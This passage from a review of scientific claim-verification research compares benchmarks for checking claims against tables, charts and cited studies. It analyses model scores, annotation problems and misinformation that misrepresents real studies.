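Du and colleagues then examined 20 of the errors Qwen3 32B made when using Python, and traced 14 of them to the dataset. The claims were vague, needed information that was not in the table, or had the wrong label. The sample is small, but if it is typical, problems in the data affect more than a fifth of the test claims. GPT-4o's results on other data are consistent with this. With written reasoning, it got 87.8% right on PubHealthTab, a set of public health claims and tables from the web that also has three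 verdicts, and 69.2% on SciTab. SciTab's harder tables and longer claims must explain some of the difference, but it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to reasoning.

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest published scores on a sample of SciTab claims with only two possible verdicts. The highest is 88, for Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is within the margin of error of the human score.

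### Which claims survive a second check

In *Table-Text Alignment*, Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025) extended SciTab to test whether models reach their verdicts for the right reasons. In the extended dataset, SciTabAlign, a model must also identify the table cells needed to check each claim, which serve as the rationale.

Four researchers in language processing went back over SciTab's 868 supported and refuted claims. If the recorded verdict was clearly right, they marked the smallest set of cells that justifies it. Only 372 claims, or 43%, reached the final test set. The filters were:

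- Ho and colleagues left out all the "not enough information" claims from the start, because these tend to be underspecified.
- The annotators set aside claims that were unclear, malformed or unsupported by the table.
- They reworded some of the faulty claims, which then served as a source of worked examples instead of test items.
- They dropped claims for which every cell in the table was marked, since such a rationale tells the reader nothing.
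- They dropped claims with missing values among the cells.

The last two filters don't test whether a claim is sound, so we can't conclude that 57% of SciTab's supported and refuted claims are faulty. Many evidently are, and the annotators sorted the problems into five types.

- Conversion errors arise when software extracts a table from a paper. In one table the column heading "0" and the value 87.9 have merged into a single cell, "0 87.9".
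- Some claims need context from the paper. One is about BLEU, a measure of translation quality, but the table has columns headed only "B" and "C".
- Others leave nothing to check, such as "Table 4 lists the EM/F1 score of different models."
- Subjective adjectives include "poor", "substantial" and "significant".
- Unclear claims refer to something that the reader can't identify, often with a pronoun.

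The example for the last type is "It closely matches the performance of ORACLE with only 0.40% absolute difference." The claim doesn't say what "it" is. The table compares several systems with Oracle on three tasks. The differences for the column headed "Ours" are 0.76, 0.17 and 0.26, which average 0.40, and every other system is much further from Oracle. A reader can therefore work out what "it" refers to by checking each column, and SciTab labels the claim as supported. But Lu and colleagues also list vague pronouns among the reasons for the verdict "not enough information", where they account for 8% of a sample, so a model has to guess how much effort the annotators were willing to put into working out what a pronoun refers to.

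SciClaimEval, the dataset Ho and colleagues later used for their competition, addresses some of these problems during annotation. The annotators gave claims with phrases like "large margin" a separate label, "subjectively supported", and prepared altered evidence only for the plainly supported ones. They also recorded how much context each claim needs: of the 1,633 items, 1,088 make sense by themselves, 330 need the preceding sentences and 215 need the full paper. Even after careful selection, a third of the claims would therefore be hard to interpret from the table and caption alone.

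### The right verdict with the wrong cells

Models gave much better verdicts on the cleaned claims than on SciTab as a whole, but they did far worse at selecting cells. The table shows macro-F1 for models that wrote out their reasoning. Ho and colleagues ran GPT-4o on only 100 claims because of the cost.

| | Verdict | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9 | 36.8 |
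| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.5 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 34.8 |
| Second human annotator | – | 78.0 |

GPT-4o selected exactly the same cells as the annotators for none of its 100 claims, and Qwen 2.5 72B did so for about 5%. Ho and colleagues conclude that the models probably do not reach their verdicts through faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that actually leads from the evidence to the answer.

These results may partly reflect how the answers were scored. Suppose that a claim depends on four cells. A model that lists those four and two row headings has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.8, but it fails the exact-match test. A model that identifies the right four cells but counts the header as the first row will get every row number wrong by one, and may score zero even though its reasoning was sound. The models had to give row and column numbers, a task that Ho and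 colleagues acknowledge is unfamiliar to most of them. Asking them to name the rows and columns, or to quote the values, would have been a fairer test.

There may also be more than one correct answer. If a claim says that system A beats system B on three measures, and A loses on two of them, the pair of scores for either of those two is enough to refute it. An annotator has to choose one pair or mark both. When a second person marked the cells for 137 claims, the overlap with the first was 78.0 (precision 75.2, recall 89.1). So people also disagree about the smallest set of cells, and they would presumably fail the exact-match test fairly often. But this disagreement can't explain why GPT-4o scored 35 and people 78.

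In a further experiment, Ho and colleagues gave four models only the cells that the annotators had marked. If the models had been relying on the wrong cells, this should have improved their verdicts considerably. Llama 3.1 70B did improve, from 75.2 to 80.1, and the two smallest models gained between one and four points. But Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 83.5 to 80.6. It had apparently been finding the numbers it needed in the full table, even though it was poor at listing them.

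It is also hard to see how GPT-4o could reach 88 without using the numbers in the table in some way. Guessing would give about 50, and in Kumar and colleagues' test on smaller models, the wording of the claims was only a weak guide to the correct verdict.

The cell lists are little help in explaining how GPT-4o reached its verdicts. Its list overlapped reasonably well with the annotators' (an F1 of at least 50) for 30 of its 88 correct verdicts and seven of its 12 wrong ones. Twelve cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in this sample a good list did not go with a correct verdict. The model may have ignored the cells it named. It is equally possible that the list was a poor record of the cells it had used, especially as selecting cells and giving verdicts were separate tasks.

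The experiment shows that GPT-4o could not reliably point a reader to the evidence in this format, which matters to anyone who wants to check its work. It is weaker evidence about how the model reached its verdicts. A more direct test is to change the numbers in the table and see whether the verdict changes. SciClaimEval does this, and the results of entries that judged each version of the table separately suggest that they did use the evidence, though imperfectly.

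### Tables from medicine, materials science and finance

All the tables in SciTab and SciTabAlign come from computer science, and most list systems and their scores. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SciAtomic, a benchmark that covers other fields as well. It has 2,568 claims about tables from machine learning papers, biomedical articles, research on polymer composites and the financial statements of large American companies. Each claim is labelled either supported or refuted.

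GPT-4o wrote the claims, and people reviewed them. The prompt called for claims that take at least five steps of calculation to check and don't state the intermediate results. It also called for figures in place of vague words, so that "significantly better" might become "12.3% higher". To write false claims, GPT-4o made small edits that reversed the meaning of a true claim, or changed an important number.

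Claims without adjectives can still be ambiguous. The prompt for writing false claims includes a worked example about water in a plastic insulating material with added silica. As the silica content rises from 5% to 12.5%, freezable water increases from 1.1 to 5.3 milligrams per gram and non-frozen water from 2.6 to 7.7. The supposedly false claim is that non-frozen water increases at a slower rate than freezable water. This is false in absolute terms, since non-frozen water gained 5.1 milligrams per gram and freezable water 4.2, but true relative to the starting amounts, since non-frozen water roughly tripled while freezable water grew almost fivefold.

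Zhang and colleagues also trained small models, including a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 350 machine learning examples. Each example breaks the reasoning into short steps: interpreting the claim, planning the checks, finding the cells for each check, calculating, and summing up.

| Accuracy (%) | Machine learning | Materials | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 75.1 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 58.1 |
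| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 90.3 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, before training | 63.0 | 59.0 | 54.1 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, after training | 80.6 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 85.7 |

Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 to 28 points on SciAtomic, compared with about four on SciTab in Du and colleagues' test. This would be expected if the main difficulty in SciAtomic is calculation, while much of the difficulty in SciTab is working out what a claim means. The small model improved in all four fields after training on only one of them, so it probably learned a general method for reading tables.

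The scores are a weaker measure of knowledge of medicine or materials. The annotators were volunteers with backgrounds in computer science, and the researchers rewrote claims that depended on information outside the table. Medicine was the hardest field for GPT-4o when it wrote out its reasoning, but the cause is unclear because the tables and claims differ so much between fields.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their training method beats GPT-4o with written reasoning. On SciAtomic, the small DeepSeek model equals GPT-4o in finance and trails it in the other three fields. It does beat GPT-4o on SciTab's 868 supported and refuted claims, with 59.2% right against 55.1%. But that figure for GPT-4o is implausibly low. The older GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 78.2 on the two-verdict test in 2023, and Du and colleagues measured 69% accuracy for GPT-4o on the harder version with three verdicts.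 The low score seems more likely to come from the prompt or from how the researchers extracted the answers than from a failure to read the tables.

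## Claims checked against figures and charts

SciTab gives a model its tables as text, with every value written out. Papers present many of their results as charts, though, and a model has to read those values from an image. If it reaches the wrong verdict, it may have misread the chart or reasoned badly about values it read correctly, and these two faults need different fixes.

### SciVer: four kinds of reasoning

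*SCIVER* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 3,000 claims about 1,113 computer science papers. Eighteen computer scientists wrote the claims, and made the false ones by adding factual errors to true ones. For each claim, the model receives an average of about 570 words from the paper, along with charts and images of tables, and labels the claim as supported or refuted. The rules exclude claims that can be checked from the text alone.

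The claims fall into four groups according to the reasoning they require:

- *Direct reasoning* uses a single piece of information. One claim is that a method called HiGen-FT beats HiGen-Va on every type of question in a quiz dataset. A bar chart shows it ahead on four types and behind on the fifth, so the verdict is "refuted".
- *Parallel reasoning* combines separate pieces. One claim says that a planning algorithm keeps collisions below 10% in every test environment, and that its rival has the stricter penalty for failure. A chart refutes the first part and a table refutes the second.
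- *Sequential reasoning* uses the result of one step in the next. To check an invented claim that the most accurate model needs less than 10 gigabytes of memory, a reader would find the most accurate model in a table and then look up its memory use in a chart.
- *Analytical reasoning* adds specialist knowledge. One claim is that more simulations in Monte Carlo tree search, a method of choosing moves by playing them out, improve performance in all games. The verdict is "refuted", because in two of the five games tested performance falls after a certain point.

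The test set has 2,000 claims, apparently 500 of each type. These are the results for some of the 21 models, all released by May 2025:

| Accuracy (%) | Direct | Parallel | Sequential | Analytical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| o4-mini | 85.0 | 80.6 | 77.6 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.6 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 |
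| Mistral Small 3.1 | 74.8 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 |
| InternVL3 38B | 65.8 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 70.4 |

Comparing these four groups gives cleaner evidence about direct evidence matching than comparing, say, SciFact with SciTab. All four use the same kind of paper, team of annotators, two verdicts and prompt, so none of those can explain a difference in scores. o4-mini scored 17 points lower on analytical claims than on direct ones, a far larger gap than chance would produce with 500 claims in each group.

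Wang and colleagues say that the best models are comparable to people on direct claims, the simpler type, but their results don't support this. The best model score on these claims is 85, against 100 for the experts. GPT-4.1 is 22 points behind the experts on direct claims and 19 behind on analytical ones, so its gap is no smaller on the simpler claims. The human scores are also very rough, because two experts judged only ten claims of each type. The difference between 100% and 90% is two mistakes in 20 judgements.

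All six commercial models scored lower on analytical claims than on direct ones, but ten of the 15 open models scored higher. Some of those ten scored close to chance, where small differences mean little, but InternVL3 38B did not.

A likely reason is that the groups also differ in their evidence. The example of a direct claim above rests entirely on a bar chart. In all three analytical examples that Wang and colleagues publish, the evidence includes a paragraph of text, which a model that is bad at reading charts can use instead. The claim about tree search also hardly needs specialist knowledge, since anyone who sees two of the curves fall can tell that it doesn't hold for "all games".

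The labels may be less certain for analytical claims too. One such claim, labelled as supported, concerns Trap-MID, a defence against attacks that try to reconstruct a model's private training data. The claim is that the defence works only if its decoys balance looking natural with misleading the attacker. The evidence is a paragraph explaining this idea and a table with good results. Qwen2.5-VL 72B answered "refuted", on the grounds that the table doesn't show that success depends on the balance. Wang and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding of the field, but many reviewers would make the same objection. The model also had no "not enough information" option, and its instructions were to treat missing evidence as a reason to reject the claim.

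SciVer gives fair support to the idea that the strongest models of early 2025 did best when they needed only one piece of evidence to check a claim, but it doesn't show that they had mastered even those claims.

### Where the errors come from

Wang and colleagues examined 100 cases from Qwen2.5-VL 72B, 25 of each type, to see what went wrong:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing or ignoring relevant evidence | 32% |
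| Misreading a chart or table | 21% |
| Failing to connect several steps | 17% |
| Relying too heavily on the text | 12% |
| Misunderstanding the field | 10% |
| Other, such as wrong arithmetic | 8% |

Most of the errors occurred before any difficult reasoning, but the error categories overlap. In the published example of a missing-evidence error, the model discusses both the right paragraph and the right table, but rejects the claim because nothing connects them.

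In an experiment on the 1,000 validation claims, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 73.3% when it received only the evidence that the annotators had marked, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B's rose from 70.2% to 75.3%. The models therefore had difficulty finding the relevant parts even within a short extract from one paper, but most of their errors remained when they were given only those parts.

*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave five small open models three tools for reading tables and figures. One returns a single row or column of a table, another turns a chart into text, and the third enlarges part of a figure. Access to the tools alone made four of the five models worse on SciVer. After they were trained to choose and use the tools, all five did better than they had by reasoning without tools. Part of the gain may come from the chart-reading tool, which is itself a stronger model.

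### MuSciClaims: which panel, and what does it show?

Figures in biology are often more crowded than a bar chart, with several panels of plots, microscope images and diagrams. Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025), in *MuSciClaims*, took real claims from the results sections of papers and altered them by hand. Each kind of alteration tests a particular ability:

- reading a direction ("high concentration" becomes "low concentration");
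- reading a comparison ("X is stronger than Y" becomes "Y is stronger than X");
- checking a quantity, such as the size of an experiment;
- connecting an observation with what it implies, which takes knowledge of the field.

For the third verdict, "not enough information", they paired each claim with an unrelated figure from the same paper. This makes the verdict easy, because a model only has to detect that the figure is about something else. In the hard cases in SciFact-Open, the evidence was relevant but not quite sufficient.

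The benchmark's first version had 918 items from the biology journal *Cell*, and the best model, o4-mini, reached a macro-F1 of 0.77. The current version has 1,515 items and adds physics and chemistry. o3 and o4-mini have the best score on it, 0.72.

Models far too often judged refuted claims to be supported. On the biology claims, GPT-4o recognised 92% of the supported claims but only 26% of the refuted ones, even when it reasoned before answering. For o4-mini, the figures were 92% and 64%.

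To find out why, Lal and colleagues ran diagnostic tests on four models using the biology claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at naming the relevant panels, with an F1 of 0.70. It found 80% of them but added many irrelevant ones. Asking models to name the panels before giving a verdict didn't help, and GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.47. On a sample of 101 items, verdicts improved when the researchers told the models which panels to look at and improved further when the researchers cut out the other panels, but the models still made many errors.

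Some of those errors are very basic misreadings of figures. Each claim comes with a simple question about its figure, such as how many days the data cover, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 78% of these questions correctly. A model that gets such a question wrong is unlikely to check the claim correctly except by luck.

Another test removed either the figure or the caption. When GPT-4o gave its verdict without reasoning first, it scored 0.52 with both and 0.50 with the caption alone. Lal and colleagues conclude that models are bad at combining the two. The benchmark's design could also contribute to this result, because a caption is often enough to show that a figure is unrelated to the claim, and that settles a third of the items. In *M2-Verify* (2026), which is much larger, with more than 469,000 items from 16 fields, figures and captions each contributed separately.

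The last test measured how often a model accepted the original claim and rejected its altered version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for about half of the pairs and GPT-4o for about a quarter. Lal and colleagues interpret the low figures as evidence that models can't follow the link between an observation and its implication. But Claude caught 54% of the alterations to an implication and 52% of those that didn't affect that link. It had trouble noticing alterations of any kind and was not particularly weak on those that require knowledge of biology.

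### The same numbers as a table and as a chart

None of these tests fully separates reading from reasoning, because a claim that is hard to read may also be hard to reason about. *Format Matters* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by keeping the claim and the numbers the same and changing only the format.

The claims came from the cleaned version of SciTab. A program could redraw 70 of its tables as charts, which left 162 claims. Each table became four charts: a bar chart in colour, one with patterns in place of colours, a line chart, and a bar chart with the methods and measures swapped. Twelve open models then judged each claim once from the table and once from each chart.

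If a model judges a claim correctly from a table but incorrectly from a chart of the same data, the likely cause is trouble reading the chart, since the model has shown that it can do the reasoning.

The researchers built a second set in the opposite direction, starting with 76 existing bar and line charts from the ChartMimic dataset. They recovered the numbers behind the charts and had annotators write 152 claims.

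| Macro-F1 | SciTab claims, table | SciTab claims, chart | ChartMimic claims, table | ChartMimic claims, chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| InternVL3 38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Two students | 94.0 | 96.0 | – | – |

On the SciTab claims, Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored about 86 out of 100 with tables and about 68 with charts. Very roughly, the chart format accounts for more than half of the 32 points it lost with charts, and errors in reasoning or faults in the data account for the rest. Its score rose to 88.0 when it received the table along with the basic chart. The students did equally well with both formats on a sample of 50 claims, so the charts contained the information needed to check them.

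On the second set, Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored only two points lower with charts than with tables and InternVL3 38B four points lower, although some other models lost much more. Ho and colleagues don't settle why the two sets differ. One plausible reason is that people had designed the ChartMimic charts to be read as charts, whereas the SciTab charts came from data that authors had chosen to present in tables. If so, the 18-point loss overstates the difficulty of the charts researchers normally publish.

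The models also received the tables as text and the charts as images, so the experiment compares text with images as much as it compares tables with charts. A third condition, with the tables shown as images, would have separated the two effects.

Kumar and colleagues used the same 162 claims to test whether three open models fail on charts because they don't extract the information or because they extract it but don't use it. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct verdict from each model's internal states, averaged over the whole input. For InternVL3 8B on the basic bar charts, the classifier was right 82.7% of the time and the model itself 56.2%. They argue that the model extracted the information, but that it didn't reach the point where the model forms its answer. If so, the failure is neither simply a misreading of the chart nor simply an error of reasoning.

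This result is interesting, but I am cautious about it because the averaged states predicted the verdict better for charts than for tables, although the models did better with tables. The classifiers may have picked up something other than the content of the chart. Each was tested on one claim after training on all the others, which often included claims about the same chart because the 162 claims covered only 70 tables. Some of those would be the edited counterpart of the test claim, with the opposite verdict. Holding out all the claims about a chart together would show how much this matters. Kumar and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

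Different models may also need different remedies. Asking models to describe the chart before giving a verdict raised InternVL3 8B's macro-F1 by 4.6 points but lowered Qwen2.5-VL 7B's by 13.5.

### SciClaimEval and the newest models

In SciVer and MuSciClaims, people made the false claims by editing true ones. In *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the dataset behind the competition described earlier, annotators edited the evidence instead of the claims. The dataset has 1,664 samples from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. To make a figure contradict its claim, the annotators swapped labels in the legend, flipped a graph, exchanged two graphs or added false data points.

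The main score is pair accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model both accepts the claim with the original evidence and rejects it with the altered version. Random guessing would score 25%.

Here the tables as well as the figures were images, which removes one of the problems with the earlier comparison, though the claims now differ between the two:

| Test set | o4-mini, macro-F1 | o4-mini, pair accuracy | People, macro-F1 |
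|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 81.7 | 65.6% | 87.9 |
| Figures | 75.4 | 53.3% | 89.6 |

The 14-point gap on figures is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the human score comes from 35 samples and has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

The dataset also supplies each table as LaTeX, HTML and JSON. In the competition, entries that used JSON did no better than those that used images. This is only weak evidence that the format doesn't matter, because a small language model produced the JSON files, and Ho and colleagues found major errors in 19 of the 100 they checked.

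o4-mini dates from April 2025, and later systems have closed much of the gap. The best competition entry that judged each version separately used Python code to check parts of each claim. According to Ho and colleagues' overview from November 2026, it got 86.5% of all verdicts right on a slightly cleaned test set. That is close to the human scores, although the overview gives no separate comparison with people on figures.

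Single models have improved less. On the development set, Claude Fable 5 reached a pair accuracy of 74.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 70.2%, compared with 68.2% for o4-mini. Nobody has measured pair accuracy for people, but it can be estimated. If a person is right 89% of the time and mistakes on the two versions are independent, both verdicts will be right about 79% of the time (0.89 × 0.89). The same calculation predicts 69% for o4-mini, close to its actual score. Claude Fable 5 may therefore be only a few points behind people.

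It is less clear whether figures are still harder than tables. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrue*, tested eleven models for the competition and found that nearly all did markedly worse on figures. The exception was the newest commercial model. But they supplied the tables as text as well as images, which gave tables an advantage. Across all the competition entries, some did better on tables and others on figures.

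Image order affects models' accuracy even on the easier task of choosing which of two images supports a claim. Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly 97% of the time when Bao and colleagues showed it the right image first, but 82% of the time when they showed it second. Nearly all the competition entries were also biased towards the first image.

Bao and colleagues also examined the remaining errors case by case and attribute most of them to wrong labels or to label swaps that nobody could detect from the image. They conclude that better models would gain little. The explanation about wrong labels is plausible, but the one about swaps is only partly convincing, because the task doesn't require detecting tampering. If the claim is that method A beats method B and the altered chart shows B ahead, a model that reads the chart correctly should answer "refuted", however natural the chart looks. A swap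 is undetectable only when the claim doesn't identify what it is about, for example if it refers to "our method" and neither the image nor the caption shows which method that is.

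## False claims that cite a real study

Most of the false claims in the benchmarks described so far are true claims that someone altered by reversing the direction of a finding, swapping two names or changing a number, so the evidence contradicts them. Health misinformation is often harder to check because it cites a real study but concludes more than the study shows. Such a claim can be wrong even when it matches the study almost word for word.

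### From monkey cells to patients

In *Chloroquine is a potent inhibitor of SARS coronavirus infection and spread*, Vincent, Bergeron and colleagues (2005) treated laboratory-grown monkey cells with chloroquine, a malaria drug, and then infected them with the virus that causes SARS. The lowest dose reduced infection by 28%, ten times as much reduced it by 53%, and a hundred times as much stopped it completely. The drug still worked when they added it five hours after the virus. They wrote that the results suggest "both prophylactic and therapeutic advantage", meaning that the drug might both prevent and treat the disease, and they called for tests in animals.

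In 2020, blog posts cited this 2005 paper as proof that chloroquine and its derivative hydroxychloroquine cure and prevent COVID-19, repeating its words "therapeutic" and "prophylactic". Science Feedback pointed out in *Blog posts inaccurately claim that a 2005 NIH study demonstrated the effectiveness* that the study tested only chloroquine, not hydroxychloroquine, and did so in cells rather than patients. It also used a different virus, which shares only 79% of its genetic sequence with the one that causes COVID-19. Chloroquine had also worked against Ebola and flu viruses in cell cultures and then failed in animals.

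No sentence in the paper contradicts the blog posts, because COVID-19 did not exist in 2005. A system that compares the claim with the closest passage will therefore tend to answer "supported". A strict reader would answer "not enough information", which is right but omits the most important point for a patient, that the cited study is no reason to take the drug. Direct evidence against the claim came only later, when multiple studies found no benefit for people with serious infections, as Science News reported in *Hydroxychloroquine can’t stop COVID-19. It’s time to move on, scientists say*.

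### Refuting a claim without counter-evidence

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that this delay is typical. False claims spread when reliable information is scarce, so a system that needs a document contradicting the claim will often find none.

One of their examples is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. No official document states that vaccine production will spare sharks. Fact-checkers instead looked into why people believed the claim, and refuted the underlying assumption that the vaccines contain squalene, a substance that comes from sharks.

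To see how common such cases are, the researchers read 100 fact-checks of false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, two American fact-checking sites. They set aside 25, for example because the claim was about a doctored image, and sorted the other 75 by how the fact-checkers had refuted the claim:

| Main method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the claim's source and the reasoning from it | 35 | 47% |
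| Showing that the source was not credible, such as a satirical article | 14 | 19% |
| Finding evidence that directly contradicts the claim | 20 | 27% |
| Pointing out that no trustworthy evidence supports the claim | 5 | 7% |
| Relying entirely on experts | 1 | 1% |

In about two thirds of these cases, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from, but a benchmark modelled on FEVER supplies only the claim's text. The sentence about sharks does not mention squalene, so a search for similar passages is unlikely to return a document about it. Most of the published examples are about politics and general news, so the proportions may well differ for scientific claims.

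Glockner and colleagues derive two requirements for benchmarks of real misinformation. The evidence must be *sufficient* for a person to justify the verdict, and it must be *unleaked*, meaning it contains no information that appeared only after fact-checkers had verified the claim. A published fact-check is excellent evidence, but a system that depends on one cannot check a claim that no one has fact-checked yet.

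They surveyed 16 datasets, and none of them combined real false claims with evidence that met both requirements:

| Datasets | Number | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact and others | 6 | Real false claims |
| Climate-FEVER, HealthVer and others | 5 | Sufficient evidence |
| LiarPlus and PolitiHop | 2 | Unleaked evidence |
| MultiFC and others | 3 | Sufficient and unleaked evidence |

The judgement on Climate-FEVER and HealthVer fits the loose labelling described earlier, where annotators could accept evidence about one part of a claim. The 2022 survey stresses that the datasets remain useful for other purposes.

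### What leaked evidence does to a model

MultiFC pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with snippets from Google results. Glockner and colleagues searched these snippets for the web addresses of fact-checking sites and for telltale words such as "hoax". They found apparent leaks for about 70% of the 16,244 false claims. In samples checked by hand, they confirmed a leak for 97 of 100 flagged claims and found one for 32 of 100 unflagged claims. These figures imply that about 77% of the false claims had leaked evidence.

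They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict PolitiFact's rating of each claim on a six-point scale. The model received only the snippets, without the claim. For 2,103 claims that had both leaked and unleaked snippets, they tested it on each kind separately, and compared it with a claim-only baseline:

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Leaked snippets | 58.5 |
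| Unleaked snippets | 25.9 |
| The claim alone | 29.5 |

When snippets were leaked, the model could often take its answer directly from a fact-checker's conclusion, but with unleaked snippets it did slightly worse than a model given no evidence. This comparison is slightly unfair to the unleaked evidence, because the training data contained many leaks and the model had learned to look for them. A model trained only on unleaked snippets might have used them better.

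On claims from Snopes, macro-F1 was about 26 with either kind of snippet. Nearly three quarters of those claims are rated "false", so a model can do about as well by favouring that answer.

### Missci: stating the missing step

When a claim cites a study, the system already knows the source, which removes one of these difficulties. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of such claims. Models have to state the assumption someone would need to make to get from the study to the claim, rather than give a verdict on the claim.

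The researchers started from 527 articles by Health Feedback, which works with scientists to review health claims. The articles contained 208 links to publications that a false claim had misrepresented, and annotators could reconstruct the argument in 184 cases. Each argument has an accurate premise, which is the part of the study that the claim builds on, and between one and five gaps in the reasoning. There are 435 gaps in total. If $P$ is the accurate premise, $F$ the set of unjustified assumptions and $c$ the claim, then

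$$P \not\Rightarrow c \quad \text{but} \quad P \cup F \Rightarrow c$$

The arrow here means "strongly supports" and not "proves", since empirical studies rarely prove anything outright.

For the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, the accurate premise is that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus. The argument has three gaps:

| Fact about the study | Unjustified assumption | Fallacy |
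|---|---|---|
| It used cell cultures | The results apply to people, because the body consists of cells | Composition |
| It used the first SARS virus | The virus that causes COVID-19 behaves the same way | False equivalence |
| It tested chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine has the same effect | False equivalence |

Missci has nine classes of fallacy:

- *Ambiguity*: using a word or phrase in two senses.
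- *Impossible expectations*: rejecting a realistic solution because it isn't perfect.
- *False equivalence*: treating two things as the same because they share a trait.
- *False dilemma*: presenting two options when there are others.
- *Biased sample*: generalising from an unrepresentative group.
- *Hasty generalisation*: generalising from too few cases.
- *Causal oversimplification*: treating an association as a cause, or one cause as the only one.
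- *Composition*: assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole, or the reverse.
- *Exclusion*: ignoring evidence that counts against the claim.

These classes overlap. For example, the claim that COVID-19 vaccines inhibit DNA repair cites a study of the virus's spike protein. The error could be ambiguity, because "spike protein" can mean the virus's version or the vaccine's, or false equivalence, because the claim relies on both versions behaving alike. Annotators could list several classes for one gap, and they agreed only moderately on the class (alpha = 0.52).

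Exclusion was the most common class, partly because almost any misuse of a study ignores something in it. Sometimes the ignored part directly contradicts the claim. For example, one claim that vaccines can damage blood vessels cites a study that concluded vaccination could protect them. Direct evidence matching might catch that error, but not the three in the hydroxychloroquine argument.

Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B by giving them the claim, the accurate premise and one fact about the study at a time. GPT-4's first answer named an accepted class for 31.7% of the gaps, compared with 22.3% for Llama 2 and 13.1% for random guessing. The researchers consider getting one gap right enough to reject a claim, and GPT-4 did this in 57% of the arguments.

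GPT-4 explained the errors better than these scores suggest. In a human evaluation, 67% to 87% of its assumptions bridged the gap between the study and the claim, depending on the prompt, but it also gave the right class of error in only about half of all cases. *MisSynth* (2025) later used synthetic data to improve this classification.

The test also helped the models a good deal, because the facts it gave them about each study were paraphrases of what fact-checkers had written. Someone had already decided that details such as the use of cell cultures mattered.

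### The same claims with the studies themselves

In *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) replaced the paraphrases with passages from the misrepresented studies. The resulting dataset, MissciPlus, has 114 arguments, 84 of them in the test set. GPT-4 Turbo found at least one gap in 62% of the test arguments when given the paraphrases and in 50% when given the passages. Both figures are for the best prompt for that version, scored by an automatic judge that is correct about 80% of the time.

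Annotators could not match 23% of the required facts to any single passage, most often because the fact concerned something the researchers had not done. For example, a study of masks may have no unmasked group, but the researchers have no reason to mention this if they weren't asking whether masks work. Even a perfect search for passages would miss such a fact.

MissciPlus can also test ordinary claim verification models. The researchers trained a small language model on existing datasets and then gave it the 84 false claims with about six passages each:

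| Training data | Accuracy on that dataset | False claims labelled "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 88.9% | 55.5% |
| HealthVer | 82.1% | 39.0% |
| CovidFact | 90.7% | 36.9% |
| All three | 84.1% | 48.8% |

A model that got 89% of SciFact's verdicts right accepted more than half of these false claims. Any verdict other than "supported" counted as a rejection, which made the test easier. The model also had to judge each passage separately, which made the test harder because it could not combine a result in one passage with a limitation in another. But the models gave much the same verdicts when a single passage contained both, so separate passages don't fully explain the errors. Training on SciFact-Open might not help much, because its labels treat support for a special case as support for the claim.

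The relevant passages also misled larger models, which received them together. GPT-4 accepted 3.6% of the false claims when it had no evidence and 27.4% when it had the passages. For GPT-3.5, the share rose from 1.6% to 38.9%. Both models may have memorized published fact-checks of these claims, which is another form of leakage, and the passages seem to have overridden what they had learned.

Asking a model to look for fallacies doesn't solve the problem. Three models that could answer that a claim contained no fallacy still reported one in 85% to 99% of the false claims and in 78% to 99% of a set of true ones. GPT-3.5 reported fallacies more often in the true claims than in the false ones.

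### The expected verdict for different reasons

*Beyond Verdicts* tests whether models that reject a misleading claim do so for the same reasons as an expert. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3 32B the 84 false claims from MissciPlus's test set, and ran each test three times. The expected verdict is always "incorrect", which is broader than "refuted". The more detailed of the two prompts defines "incorrect" to include claims that misrepresent a study as well as claims that the study contradicts.

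The table compares the models' answers without any evidence to their answers with the full study and the detailed prompt:

| | "Incorrect", no study | "Incorrect", full study | "Supported", full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 74.6% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82.1% | 73.4% | 23.8% |
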